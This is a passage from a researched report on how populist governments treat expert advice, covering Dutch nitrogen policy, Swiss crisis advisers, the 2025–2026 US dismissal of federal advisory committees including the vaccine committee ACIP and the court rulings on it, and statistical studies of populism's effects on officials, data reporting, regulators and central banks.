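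The review did not end the dispute, because most of what farmers stood to lose did not depend on it. Even a perfect model could not determine how many cows the country should keep or who should pay for having fewer. In June 2022 the government published a map of regional targets requiring emissions cuts of 70 percent or more in some areas, and bigger protests followed. The Farmer-Citizen Movement, a party founded in 2019, won the most votes in the provincial elections of March 2023. It joined the national government the next year and took charge of the agriculture ministry.

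RIVM kept its role even then, partly because judges had made nitrogen a legal problem. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the vulnerable nature areas below harmful nitrogen levels by the end of 2030. Officials cannot show that they have met such a target without calculations like RIVM's. A minister who distrusted the institute would have had to find someone else whose calculations would satisfy a court.

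The protests combined technical and populist criticism. Farmers asked for more measurements, and Hordijk's committee agreed with them. Some protesters also said the crisis was a pretext for taking farmers' land, an accusation that reviewing a model could not settle.

### Three Swiss crises

Schlaufer, Mavrot and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges to the Legitimacy of Scientific Policy Advice in Three Swiss Crises*, used interviews and documents to compare criticism of expert advice in the Covid pandemic, the global financial crisis and the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, after which Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power. They found that critics mostly challenged the institutions through which experts gave advice, rather than the scientific knowledge or the individual experts.

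Schlaufer and colleagues attribute the criticism to three connected factors. Advice attracted more criticism when the government had no settled process for obtaining it and when the resulting measures intruded further into people's lives. Politicians also attacked the science because they opposed the decision.

An earlier article by the same team (Mavrot, Schlaufer and colleagues 2024, in *Taskforces*) describes two of the crises in more detail, drawing on 25 interviews with members of the federal government, officials and scientists. In the financial crisis, ministers took advice from finance ministry staff and the national bank. These advisers had discussed such a crisis intensively for two or three years beforehand, and one interviewee said they shared a "unity of doctrine". They worked in secret to avoid a panic. Parliament and the public questioned the rescue of the bank UBS only afterwards,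 when it was too late to change.

University scientists started Switzerland's Covid task force. Its members had rarely worked with the authorities, and they sometimes criticised the government in public before anyone had agreed who should speak about what. Switzerland already had a permanent commission on pandemic preparedness, but the administration did not activate it and it did not act on its own, according to the Swiss Science Council's *Scientific policy advice in times of crisis* (2022). The council found that the task force still kept its independence and influenced policy. The task force had recruited its own members, but the council recommended that the heads of six science organisations choose the members of future ones. It also recommended that serious disagreements with officials go to the government and parliament.

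These comparisons make a plausible case for setting up advisory bodies before a crisis, but other differences between the cases could also explain the outcomes. The bank rescue had a settled advisory process, but it also took place in secret and didn't force businesses to close. Covid restrictions affected everyone for months, and might have provoked just as much anger if a permanent commission had recommended them. Sweden relied on its permanent health agency during the pandemic and still faced fierce criticism from other scientists.

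The Swiss pattern did not hold in Brazil either, where Bolsonaro attacked both the data and the man in charge of them. Swiss governments include most of the large parties, so Swiss politicians may have less reason to call a government scientist a liar. Schlaufer and colleagues add that good advisory processes alone cannot solve the problem of populist attacks, which they regard as more structural.

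### What recurs across Europe

Patel screened 1,569 records and included 17 documents in the review for the European branch of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA). Most of the research covers single countries, and the search terms favoured places where people were already arguing openly about experts.

Governments in these studies usually change whose advice they take and seldom do without advisers. In stable democracies, ministers turn to consultants, think tanks and political aides whose views they like, but they generally leave their critics' funding alone. But in Hungary and Poland, according to interviews with 53 people from think tanks, governments moved public money from critical organisations to friendly ones, attacked the critics' reputations, and closed the consultation bodies through which critics had reached officials. Friendly organisations rarely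 faced the same scrutiny, even when their work was openly ideological.

Whether a government tries to decide who may count as an expert is a more useful sign of a populist attack than a politician's tone. Such a government has to act against independent committees as well as its own advisers. Johnson removed only Nutt, who was soon chairing his own independent drugs committee, and left other scientists free to criticise the Home Secretary. The test is imperfect, because governments can try to control who counts as an expert without being populist. Patel treats populism and the erosion of democratic checks as separate problems that often overlap.

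Patel also reports that critics tend to attack institutions more than scientific knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it comes largely from the Swiss study, which the review counts under two of its three headings. A comparison of Denmark and Sweden found that civil servants were more willing to criticise ministers in Sweden, where ministers have more political aides, and more responsive to what ministers wanted in Denmark, where they have fewer. Perhaps ministers who have aides to handle the politics can more easily let experts disagree.

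Experts who lose access to government have found different ways to continue their work. During the pandemic, a group of British scientists set up Independent SAGE, a public rival to the government's scientific committee. In Poland, some think tanks joined protests and signed petitions. Russian think tanks that were out of favour with the government wrote in technical language and avoided discussing its domestic failures. This let some of them keep a little influence, but only on subjects where the government didn't mind hearing from them.

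## The removal of US federal advisers in 2025 and 2026, and the vaccine committee case

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States had about 1,000 federal advisory committees, 273 of them in the health department. The government closed about 160 in the fiscal year that ended that September, nearly all of them under Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Since 1997, governments had closed an average of 39 a year and had usually created slightly more than they closed. For almost a third of the committees closed that year, the overseeing agency had recommended keeping them.

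The closures followed Trump's executive order of February 19, 2025, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*. Trump justified the order by saying that a smaller government would waste less, reduce inflation, promote "American freedom and innovation" and be more accountable to the people. He named six committees for closure, including ones on long Covid and health equity, and gave three of his assistants 30 days to list others that were "unnecessary". He did not define "unnecessary" and, unlike in his 2019 order, set no quota.

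### Which committees closed

Some of the closures look reasonable. The health equity committee had never met, the Food and Drug Administration's arthritis committee had met infrequently in recent years, and the Energy Department merged six specialist panels into one. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 75 closures in the health department in 2025. But 49 of those committees belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and most of these graded grant applications rather than advising on policy. The NIH handed much of that grading to ad hoc panels, which do not have to follow FACA's rules on balance and openness.

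Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several NIH advisory panels, said in a *Nature* analysis, reprinted in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, that some committees become obsolete and that the government is wise to review them regularly. But she thought the government had lost an important source of public scrutiny by closing so many.

Other closures are harder to justify as routine administrative cuts. One of the closed committees, made up of fruit and vegetable growers, cost $81,000 in its last full year, mostly for travel to Washington, and one member said it would have met online. The Transportation Department lost a committee on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft that it had wanted to keep. The Labor Department closed a panel of experts on employment statistics, saying the panel's work was complete, although it was still helping to modernise the government's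 surveys. About five months later, Trump fired the head of the statistics bureau, whom he accused without evidence of manipulating job figures.

Congress had created more than 580 of the committees, and officials could not close many of these on their own, but they could dismiss the members or stop calling meetings. The Homeland Security Department dismissed everyone on about a dozen boards and appointed new members to one, including Rudy Giuliani and the founder of Bikers for Trump. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed at least four of the nine members of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, although Congress prescribes its mix of members. When the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the purge in mid-2026, the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose findings affect which preventive care insurers must cover, had not met since March 2025. Health department committees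 held 91 open meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

Some of this decline began long before Trump's second term. The Food and Drug Administration consulted its committees on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 and only 6 percent in 2021, so a regulator can come to consult its advisers less without dismissing them.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

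Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended who should get which vaccines. Its working groups review the evidence, the members vote in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then adopts, changes or rejects their recommendation. Directors almost always adopted it.

Several laws tie vaccine coverage and funding to these votes. Most private insurers must cover ACIP-recommended vaccines at no charge to patients. Medicaid and the veterans' health system must cover them too, and a federal programme buys vaccines for uninsured and low-income children from a list that ACIP draws up. Like the Congressional Budget Office, ACIP did routine work that others depended on and had a procedural role set by law.

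Without consulting ACIP, Kennedy ordered the CDC on May 27, 2025, to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, as the federal judge Brian Murphy recounts in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On June 9, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee.

Kennedy gave two reasons for dismissing the members: conflicts of interest and public trust. *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips) quotes him as calling the members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", and notes that they had disclosed their conflicts in detail. A member can disclose a payment and still let it affect a vote, but disclosure lets critics identify which members had ties and which votes those ties might have affected. Kennedy dismissed everyone at once, without distinguishing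 between members on this basis. His claim about public trust needs evidence from opinion polls.

Kennedy's choice of replacements is better evidence of his aims, since a critic worried only about industry money would have wanted carefully vetted vaccine experts without such ties. Selecting a member used to take about two years, and candidates had to submit conflict-of-interest and ethics forms. Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the dismissals. Murphy estimated that, even on the most generous view, finding and choosing them took less than four months.

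By March 2026 the committee had 15 members, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon, an emergency doctor, and a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Murphy accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, but found that "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines". The six included the two newest members, whom he assumed to be qualified without examining their records.

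### The new committee's votes

At its first meeting, in June 2025, the new committee appointed by Kennedy voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In September it recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). It also moved Covid vaccines from "routine" to a category in which patients decide individually with a doctor or other health professional. In December it voted 8 to 3 that parents should decide individually about hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, when the mother has tested negative for the virus.

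The votes on Covid and hepatitis B moved some decisions from experts to patients and parents, which resembles the demand in science-related populism that ordinary people should decide. Kennedy also used populist language when he described a corrupt panel that served industry. But he mainly disputed which experts should have authority, rather than expert authority itself. He filled the committee with doctors and academics instead of ordinary people, and he defended his changes as better science.

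The department made its biggest change without waiting for the vaccine committee's advice, even though Kennedy had replaced the committee's members with people he chose himself. On January 5, 2026, Jim O'Neill, who then headed the CDC, cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. He acted on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies, after Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other developed countries. O'Neill also cited talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. The assessment behind his decision mentioned two of the new committee's votes, but the committee had no part in the other changes.

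### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the committee's votes and 13 of the 15 appointments while the case continued.

Congress tied benefits to ACIP by naming the committee in the laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans and children's vaccines. Murphy reasoned that those references would be pointless if a CDC director could rewrite the vaccine schedule alone, so the director must at least consider what ACIP recommends. The government argued that its general power to advise the states on health left the schedule to its own discretion, and that no court could review it. When Murphy asked whether a judge could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said no.

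Murphy's ruling on the appointments relied on FACA's balance rule, which covers the work a committee has to do as well as its points of view. ACIP's charter, which Kennedy had signed, called for members with expertise in vaccines or immunisation. Murphy found no evidence of such expertise for six members and too little for three more. He concluded that a committee of non-experts could not represent the range of views among people who study vaccines. He suspended those nine members, and he suspended four others because he found that a flawed selection process had tainted the whole committee.

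Other judges may not follow Murphy. Judge Cronan, ruling on the Religious Liberty Commission four months later, thought courts should enforce the balance rule only in extreme cases. Murphy had a firmer standard because ACIP's charter specified the expertise its members needed. But the health department can change the charter, and has since revised it to broaden ACIP's scope and focus on the risks of vaccines, which could make a similar set of members easier to defend.

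The 17 dismissed members had plenty of technical expertise, but it gave them no right to their seats, and Murphy did not reinstate them. He suspended their successors, however, and their lack of expertise was reason enough for him to do so.

### A committee that cannot vote

With only two active members, ACIP has no quorum and cannot add, change or withdraw any vaccine recommendation. In the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) point out that they had asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as needed to correct any imbalance. The vaccine schedule from before January 2026 remains in force, so the dismissed advisers and their predecessors still influence which vaccines insurers must cover, although they cannot respond to new evidence.

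The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, so the older schedule would stay in place even if the government won. At the hearing in Boston on October 6, its lawyer said that Kennedy wanted to rebuild the committee but feared that any new appointments would also end up in court. David Barron, the chief judge, complained that Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the members, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). One possible basis was a law that lets courts "postpone" an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect.

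The judges also struggled with who had suffered an injury. FACA covers committees that advise, so the medical groups had argued that ACIP's recommendations usually take effect only once the CDC director adopts them. The government used this argument against them, saying that if the director's decision is what matters, the choice of members harms nobody and doctors should challenge the decision instead. Malone and Malone report in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* that another judge asked whether the pediatricians would have suffered an injury if Kennedy's members had adopted exactly what the pediatricians wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

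The government was also inconsistent about ACIP's role. It had called the committee "purely advisory" when defending O'Neill's decision to bypass it, but complained in its appeal that suspending the members had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

Legal experts told The Guardian that Kennedy could appoint new members through the proper procedure without waiting for the court, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. On October 30 the CDC published a call for nominees. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* reports that ACIP had by then cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 24–26, 2027. The appeal was still pending in mid-November. At the start of December 2026, Kennedy had seated no replacements, and the committee still lacked a quorum.

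Both sides have raised suspicions about the delay. In June, the medical groups told the appeals court that the health department had itself stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Robert Malone, who co-chaired the suspended committee, has mentioned speculation that officials wanted to avoid a meeting before the November elections.

### The case for Kennedy's changes

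Supporters of Kennedy's dismissals can point to a recent precedent, which Malone and Malone describe in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. In 2021, Joe Biden's environment chief, Michael Regan, removed the members of two major science panels and appointed new ones. Some of the removed advisers sued under the same balance rule that the pediatricians invoked, and a federal court rejected their claims. Dismissing a whole committee was therefore not unheard of, and the ruling shows why a health secretary might have expected to get away with it. The precedent does not address Murphy's finding that most of Kennedy's replacements lacked the expertise that the committee's charter required.

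There was also a case for reviewing the vaccine schedule. Government lawyers called the American recommendations "a high outlier in the international community", and a country that recommends more vaccines than its peers has reason to ask why. The comparison alone does not show whether the US should recommend fewer, because countries differ in how common a disease is and how well their health systems find people at risk. ACIP was the obvious body to examine those differences, and by January 2026 Kennedy had already filled it with people he chose.

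Woodward and Zorn raise the more general objection that Murphy's member-by-member review could become a template for judges to vet advisers throughout the government. An elected president's health secretary would then have to persuade a judge that each committee contains the right experts. The objection has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a judge. But Congress wrote the balance rule to limit the executive's discretion over committees, and nobody could enforce it if courts never looked at who the members were.

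A White House spokesman defended the wider purge by saying that a glut of redundant committees had done little to inform policy during the Covid pandemic. A health department spokeswoman added that the earlier committees had "allowed the United States to remain the sickest developed nation". Her argument is weak because advisers do not control health spending, diet or access to care. Bad outcomes also do not prove that the advice was bad, since governments may not have followed it.

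### A flu vaccine without a recommendation

On August 5, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration approved mFLUSIVA, Moderna's flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. It is the first flu vaccine to use mRNA, the technology behind several Covid vaccines. Kennedy has criticised mRNA vaccines and cancelled contracts to develop new ones. In September, the CDC kept the previous year's list of recommended flu vaccines, which left out mFLUSIVA, but it attributed this to "legal uncertainties and inquiries" rather than to concerns about mRNA, according to AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*.

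The effect on patients depends on which law governs their coverage. People on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, get the vaccine free because Congress wrote flu vaccines directly into Medicare law. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Medicare has set a payment of about $171 a dose. Private insurers, which cover most people between 50 and 64, have to pay only for vaccines that ACIP has recommended. Older flu vaccines are already recommended and remain free.

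IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma whose doctor recommended the new vaccine. He had trouble finding a pharmacy that stocked it, then had to pay $40 because his insurer said ACIP had not recommended it. In some states, pharmacists cannot give a vaccine without the committee's recommendation.

The gap could last for years. Insurers have time to adjust before they must follow a new recommendation. For plans that follow the calendar year, a recommendation made in January 2027 would take effect in January 2029. If ACIP next votes at its scheduled February meeting, Kroening's insurer could lawfully refuse to cover the vaccine for two more winters. The exception is Covid vaccines, which Congress requires insurers to cover within 15 days of a recommendation.

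Laws that tie benefits to a committee's advice helped the pediatricians restore the older schedule, because O'Neill had ignored a body that Congress had named. But these laws also make patients depend on a committee that a health secretary can leave empty. Tying benefits to a type of vaccine avoids this problem.

### Advice from outside government

Medical societies that used to work with ACIP now produce their own recommendations, with help from the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota. They review the kind of evidence that ACIP used to hear, but do not debate it in public. Most of their advice matches what the CDC recommended before Kennedy arrived, with some updates. For most of the country, ACIP had recommended vaccinating pregnant women between September and January against respiratory syncytial virus, which can be dangerous to newborns. The societies extended the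 period to the beginning of March because the virus sometimes circulates for longer. They also list the new mRNA flu vaccine as an option.

Insurers have largely gone along with them. Their trade association decided to follow the societies' choices and says its members will keep covering all the vaccines ACIP had recommended, free of charge, through the end of 2027. The commitment is voluntary, and the societies cannot force insurers to pay. Kroening's bill shows that an insurer can still refuse to pay for a vaccine the societies consider suitable.

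States have tried to fill some of the gaps. An alliance of 15 Democratic governors coordinates on public health and has criticised federal plans to change the categories of vaccine recommendations. As of December 2025, eight states required insurers they regulate to cover more vaccines than federal law requires. But those laws do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, which cover about two-thirds of Americans with job-based insurance. So the vaccines a family gets free may now depend on where they live and who employs them.

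The substitutes are open to the same charge that Kennedy made against ACIP. The American Academy of Pediatrics receives money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. The article presents the views of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led. The funding does not show that the academy's advice is wrong, but private societies do not have to follow FACA's rules on openness, as ACIP did.

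There is little evidence on whether doctors follow the societies. The closest figures are for hepatitis B vaccination, which the societies still recommend at birth. The Insider's *В США доля привитых от гепатита B младенцев упала до 66%*, a Russian-language report on a study in *NEJM Evidence*, says that about 66 percent of newborns received the vaccine in 2026, down from 80 percent in 2022. The fall began in 2023, before Kennedy took office, and sped up after his appointment. The researchers think distrust of vaccines and parents' confusion over the changing recommendations probably explain it. The figures do not show how many doctors advised the vaccine or how many parents declined it.

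Scientists in other fields have also formed replacement committees. When the Commerce Department closed the Census Bureau's scientific committee in March 2025, its members set up an independent version and published recommendations. In March 2026 researchers created a rival to the federal autism committee after the health department appointed 21 new members to it, at least eight of whom supported the discredited theory that vaccines cause autism. Such groups keep experts working together and may be ready to return under a later government, but officials don't have to read their advice.

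Doctors may now distrust the administration's vaccine advice even when their own field is reaching the same conclusion. In 2024 ACIP began studying whether one dose of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes several cancers, might protect children as well as two. Kennedy's dismissals derailed that work. The January schedule, which Murphy later suspended, then cut the recommendation to one dose. The American Academy of Pediatrics is reviewing the same question and may agree with Kennedy. Jason Schwartz, who studies health agencies at Yale, thinks that many doctors would still be suspicious of the administration's recommendation, even if their own field was moving towards the same view.

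## Statistical studies of what populist governments do to expert institutions

Statistical studies estimate what populist governments do on average, and they include the less publicized cases that histories of famous quarrels leave out. Most of these studies cover civil servants, regulators or central banks rather than advisory bodies.

### Italian towns that populists narrowly won

*A Costly Commitment*, by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, concentrates on close elections because a simple comparison of towns with and without populist mayors would mislead. Voters may turn to a populist because the town hall is already failing, and its senior officials might have left no matter who won.

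A regression discontinuity design can estimate how populist mayors affect town officials by comparing towns where a populist narrowly won with similar towns where one narrowly lost. When the margin is, say, 40 votes, the result is almost a matter of luck. Across many such elections, the two groups of towns should therefore be alike on average in everything except who became mayor. If their officials then fare differently, the mayor is the likely cause. The "discontinuity" is the sudden jump in the outcome that researchers look for at the point where a narrow defeat becomes a narrow victory.

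Bellodi and colleagues collected 7,897 Italian mayoral elections between 1998 and 2020 in which a populist ran against at least one non-populist. Their list of populist parties comes from a database that academics maintain, and includes the League, the Five Star Movement and Brothers of Italy. Populists won 27 percent of the elections. The estimates gave the most weight to the closest races.

Bellodi and colleagues measured turnover among the managers who run a town's departments by adding a year's arrivals and departures and dividing by the number of managers. The average was 0.23, and electing a populist mayor raised it by 0.13. In a town with four managers, that means about one extra arrival or departure every two years. The share of managers with a university degree fell by 13 percentage points. The share of contracts that ran over budget was about 5 percentage points higher under populist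 mayors.

Bellodi and colleagues attribute this to populists' promises. Voters who distrust politicians want simple commitments they can check, such as a basic income or an end to immigration. An official who reports that the town cannot afford such a promise is an obstacle, even if the mayor believes the report. This motive for dismissal should apply less to advisers, who cannot obstruct a policy by refusing to carry it out.

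Managers might also have left by choice because they disliked the new mayor. Personnel records give some evidence against this, since voluntary departures hardly changed while forced ones rose. But the largest increase was in a category called "other reasons", which covers more than a third of all recorded departures, and the records contain only 60 outright firings in 19 years.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Populist winners were 12 percentage points less likely than other winners to be sitting mayors, and any new mayor may bring in new people. The effects remained when Bellodi and colleagues left out sitting mayors and newcomers from the party already in power. They also tested false thresholds, such as a defeat by ten points, where nothing should change. About 17 percent of these tests still showed a jump, which is more worrying because it suggests that the method sometimes finds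 effects that are not there. However, only the real threshold produced jumps in four or more of the five outcomes at once.

The results also describe an average for towns with close races, so they cannot explain why a particular manager left or what a populist would do after a landslide. Italian mayors have unusual freedom over senior staff. They can end a manager's temporary contract and push permanent managers out by giving them worse jobs. They have much less control over ordinary employees, among whom the effects were much smaller and turnover moved slightly in the opposite direction. This pattern fits the American cases, in which officials dismissed advisers they could remove at will.

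### The data that governments send abroad

Populists could also weaken expert institutions by cutting their budgets and staff. In *Global Governance under Populism*, Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) looked for signs of this in the scientific data that governments send to international organisations. They examined 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment from 1990 to 2018, and compared each country's data before, during and after populist rule.

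Under a populist, three or four more of the 252 indicators were missing in a given year. This is a small increase, since about 60 percent of the data were missing anyway. It appeared in figures that came straight from governments. Carnegie and colleagues found no significant increase in figures estimated by outside organisations, or in the World Bank's other indicators, which are mostly economic. This pattern suggests that something changed in how populist governments handled science. The crises that bring populists to power could also disrupt data collection, but the result held when the researchers accounted for economic crises, growth and unemployment.

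They also checked developed countries' greenhouse gas figures against independent estimates. The gap between the two was about 25 percent larger under populists. For example, a gap of 8 million tonnes would grow to 10 million. Their plain-language summary, *Populists are Attacking Science to Undermine Global Governance* (2024), describes this as "a 25 percent gap" between reported and independent emissions, which makes the error sound far bigger than it was.

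The errors went in both directions, so they are poor evidence that populists hid emissions. Carnegie and colleagues think lost staff and funding are the more likely cause, partly because independent experts check these reports, which would make deliberate cheating difficult. Their broader claim that populists also withhold data on purpose rests mainly on interviews and examples.

Reporting tended to recover within three years of a populist's departure. The evidence for this is thin, because a direct comparison of the two years before and after departure had only 33 observations and showed no statistically significant improvement. The World Bank also fills in old gaps, and it has done so more often for years of populist rule, so the original gaps were probably larger than they appear in the current data.

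Brazil's space institute, which kept measuring deforestation throughout Bolsonaro's presidency, fits this pattern of modest and reversible damage, but PSAC and the Office of Technology Assessment do not, since neither was ever re-established. Rebuilding a body whose members have left may be harder than resuming a survey.

Arias, Carnegie and Clark found that populist governments were more likely to appoint under-qualified representatives to the United Nations, but only in powerful states.

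### Who gets to meet the regulator

A government can leave its regulators in place and still change which outside experts they hear. *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, by Labanino and Dobbins, draws on a survey from 2019 and 2020 that asked more than 400 energy, health care and higher education interest groups about their contacts with regulators. In Czechia, Hungary and Poland, which all had populist governments at the time, groups with good access to the ruling parties could expect to meet regulators every month, while groups without it could expect one meeting a year at most. In Slovenia, which did not yet have a populist government, groups met regulators about twice a year whatever their political connections.

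The Czech result is the most surprising. The prime minister, Andrej Babiš, promised a government of experts, and Czech democracy had declined much less than Hungary's or Poland's, yet political connections mattered at least as much for access to regulators as they did in Poland. A populist who praises expertise may therefore still oversee regulators who mostly meet with his political allies.

However, Slovenia is the only non-populist country in the comparison, and it is much smaller than the others, so its officials and interest groups may know one another anyway. The survey was also run only once, so it cannot show whether connections mattered less in Hungary or Poland before the populists won. Patel reviews interviews with think tanks in those two countries that do suggest a change, because governments there closed consultation bodies that their critics had used. Neither the survey nor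 the interviews show whether regulators acted on what they heard in the meetings.

### Central banks under pressure

Central banks set interest rates rather than advise on them, but they are a useful comparison because most have strong legal protection and influential supporters in financial markets. If populists can get what they want from central banks, a statute alone is unlikely to protect an adviser.

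Populist governments put more pressure on central banks than other governments do. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) compares 32 central banks between 2010 and early 2019 and finds political pressure about twice as common where the leader's speeches were at least somewhat populist. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to search more than 9,000 analysts' reports for signs that governments had publicly pressured central banks. Populist governments did so more often. Interest rates tended to fall after they applied pressure, while pressure from other governments had no such effect. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds* reports that the most populist governments could get rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points.

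Gavin and Manger explain this as a kind of bargaining. A public fight hurts both sides, and a government that is willing to accept the damage can often make the bank give way without changing the law. Financial markets can deter such a government, because investors who expect higher inflation may punish it. Liz Truss faced a similar constraint in 2022, after her government bypassed Britain's budget forecasters.

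Researchers disagree about whether central banks' legal protections have held under populism. In *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan followed about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that legal independence fell as populist rhetoric rose within a country. The estimated fall was 4.6 percentage points on one index of central bank law and 11.7 on another, so its size is quite uncertain. Thies (2022), in a paper with the same title, used different measures and concluded that today's populism is not a direct threat, though he found some evidence that left-wing populists weaken the legal protections. Gavin and Manger also describe changes to central bank statutes as uncommon. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because large changes in a few countries could lower the average while most laws stayed the same.

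A law protecting a central bank's independence may not help much, even if it stays intact. De Haan (2025) reviews a study by Binder in which political pressure on central banks was associated with higher inflation, and legal independence made no statistically significant difference to this association. The law could still have a modest benefit that is hard to detect.

Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove central bank governors early. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissals alarm investors, and that governments may get enough of what they want by pressuring governors instead. By contrast, Kennedy dismissed the members of the vaccine committee, and Bolsonaro dismissed Ricardo Galvão. The most likely reason for the difference is that investors may sell a country's bonds if its central bank governor is fired, but have little reason to do so when a vaccine committee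 loses its members.

Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025) argue in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State* that many independent regulators have no visible group of supporters to defend them, whereas courts and central banks have built strong reputations over time. This argument is close to Carpenter's theory of reputation. Yesilkagit and colleagues add that research on regulators under populist rule is still scant, so nobody has properly tested the argument.

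### How long agencies last

Researchers who study closures usually estimate a termination hazard, which is the chance that an existing body will close in the coming year. This is more useful than an average lifespan because many bodies still exist when a study ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. Assuming the total number of American advisory committees stayed similar, their hazard was roughly 16 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with about 4 percent in an average year since 1997.

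*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) traced 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had been terminated by the end of that period, though Lewis's own text says 62 percent. Many of these terminations were reorganisations, because Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere.

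The table shows how various circumstances changed an agency's hazard, with the other factors in Lewis's model held constant.

| Circumstance | Hazard compared with an agency without it |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half |
| The president's party differs from that of the president in office when the agency began | 1.7 times |
| The same party controls the presidency and Congress | 2 times |
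| The country is at war | 2.6 times |
| The agency is meant to be temporary | 3.7 times |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

Party politics therefore endangers agencies even without populism. The danger was greatest when one party had created an agency while in full control of government and the other party later took full control. Lewis calculated that this more than tripled the hazard.

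Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies lasted significantly longer when Congress had limited the president's control over them. Congress can do this by giving an agency's leaders fixed terms, capping the number from any one party, or writing detailed instructions into the law. It can also exempt the agency from the White House's budget review or from the president's power to reorganise the government, which Nixon used to abolish the Office of Science and Technology. A new majority can repeal these protections, but Lewis's explanation is that a protected agency tends to do what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. But Congress may protect the agencies it values most, and it might have kept those anyway.

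*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) argues that politicians close agencies only after learning about them, so an agency's risk of closure can rise after its early years. It also finds closures less likely when the deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money. The Office of Technology Assessment is an exception, since Congress stopped funding it while trying to balance the budget.

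These studies are seriously limited as evidence of how populists treat advisory bodies. Lewis excluded bodies whose only function was to advise, and his analysis compares parties, not populists with non-populists. A statute might protect an advisory committee less than it protects an agency that pays benefits or issues licences, because fewer people would notice if the committee disappeared. Lewis's definition would also count the vaccine committee as surviving, although it has too few members to vote.

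British governments face fewer obstacles to closing agencies. In countries like Britain, power alternates between two large, disciplined parties, and few other institutions can block a new majority (Greasley and Hanretty 2016). James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. The tendency was stronger when an agency received a lot of media attention, perhaps because a minister makes more of a mark by closing a well-known agency. This conflicts with the American pairs, in which low visibility offered little protection. Whether prominence helps or harms a body may depend on whether ministers and other powerful people need it.

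### Whether competence made a difference

None of these studies isolates the effect of technical credibility, which would require comparing experts who differed in their reputation for being right but were otherwise in the same position. James and colleagues come closest. They found that an agency's performance against its official targets was unrelated to its risk of closure, and that replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Ministers were evidently not closing agencies only for poor performance. However, targets are a rough measure of expertise, because an agency can meet a target such as answering letters on time without anyone trusting its judgment.

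The Italian results are harder to interpret. Populist mayors may have counted a degree against a manager, as Di Tella and Rotemberg's model would suggest if it applied to officials. It is equally possible that they chose managers for loyalty and that the loyal candidates happened to have fewer degrees. A degree is also an imperfect sign of competence, since a manager without one may have run the town's finances well for 30 years.

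Labanino and Dobbins found that interest groups met regulators more often if they had invested in providing expertise and developing their own organisations. This is mildly encouraging for experts, but the investments included lobbyists and fundraising, so money and persistence may explain the meetings better than technical skill does. Political connections still made a large difference in the three populist countries.

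A better test would follow many advisory bodies with different track records under the same populist government. The thousand or so American committees that existed in January 2025 would be a good sample if researchers recorded both which committees officials closed and whose advice they followed.

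## Surveys and experiments on whether credentials persuade the public

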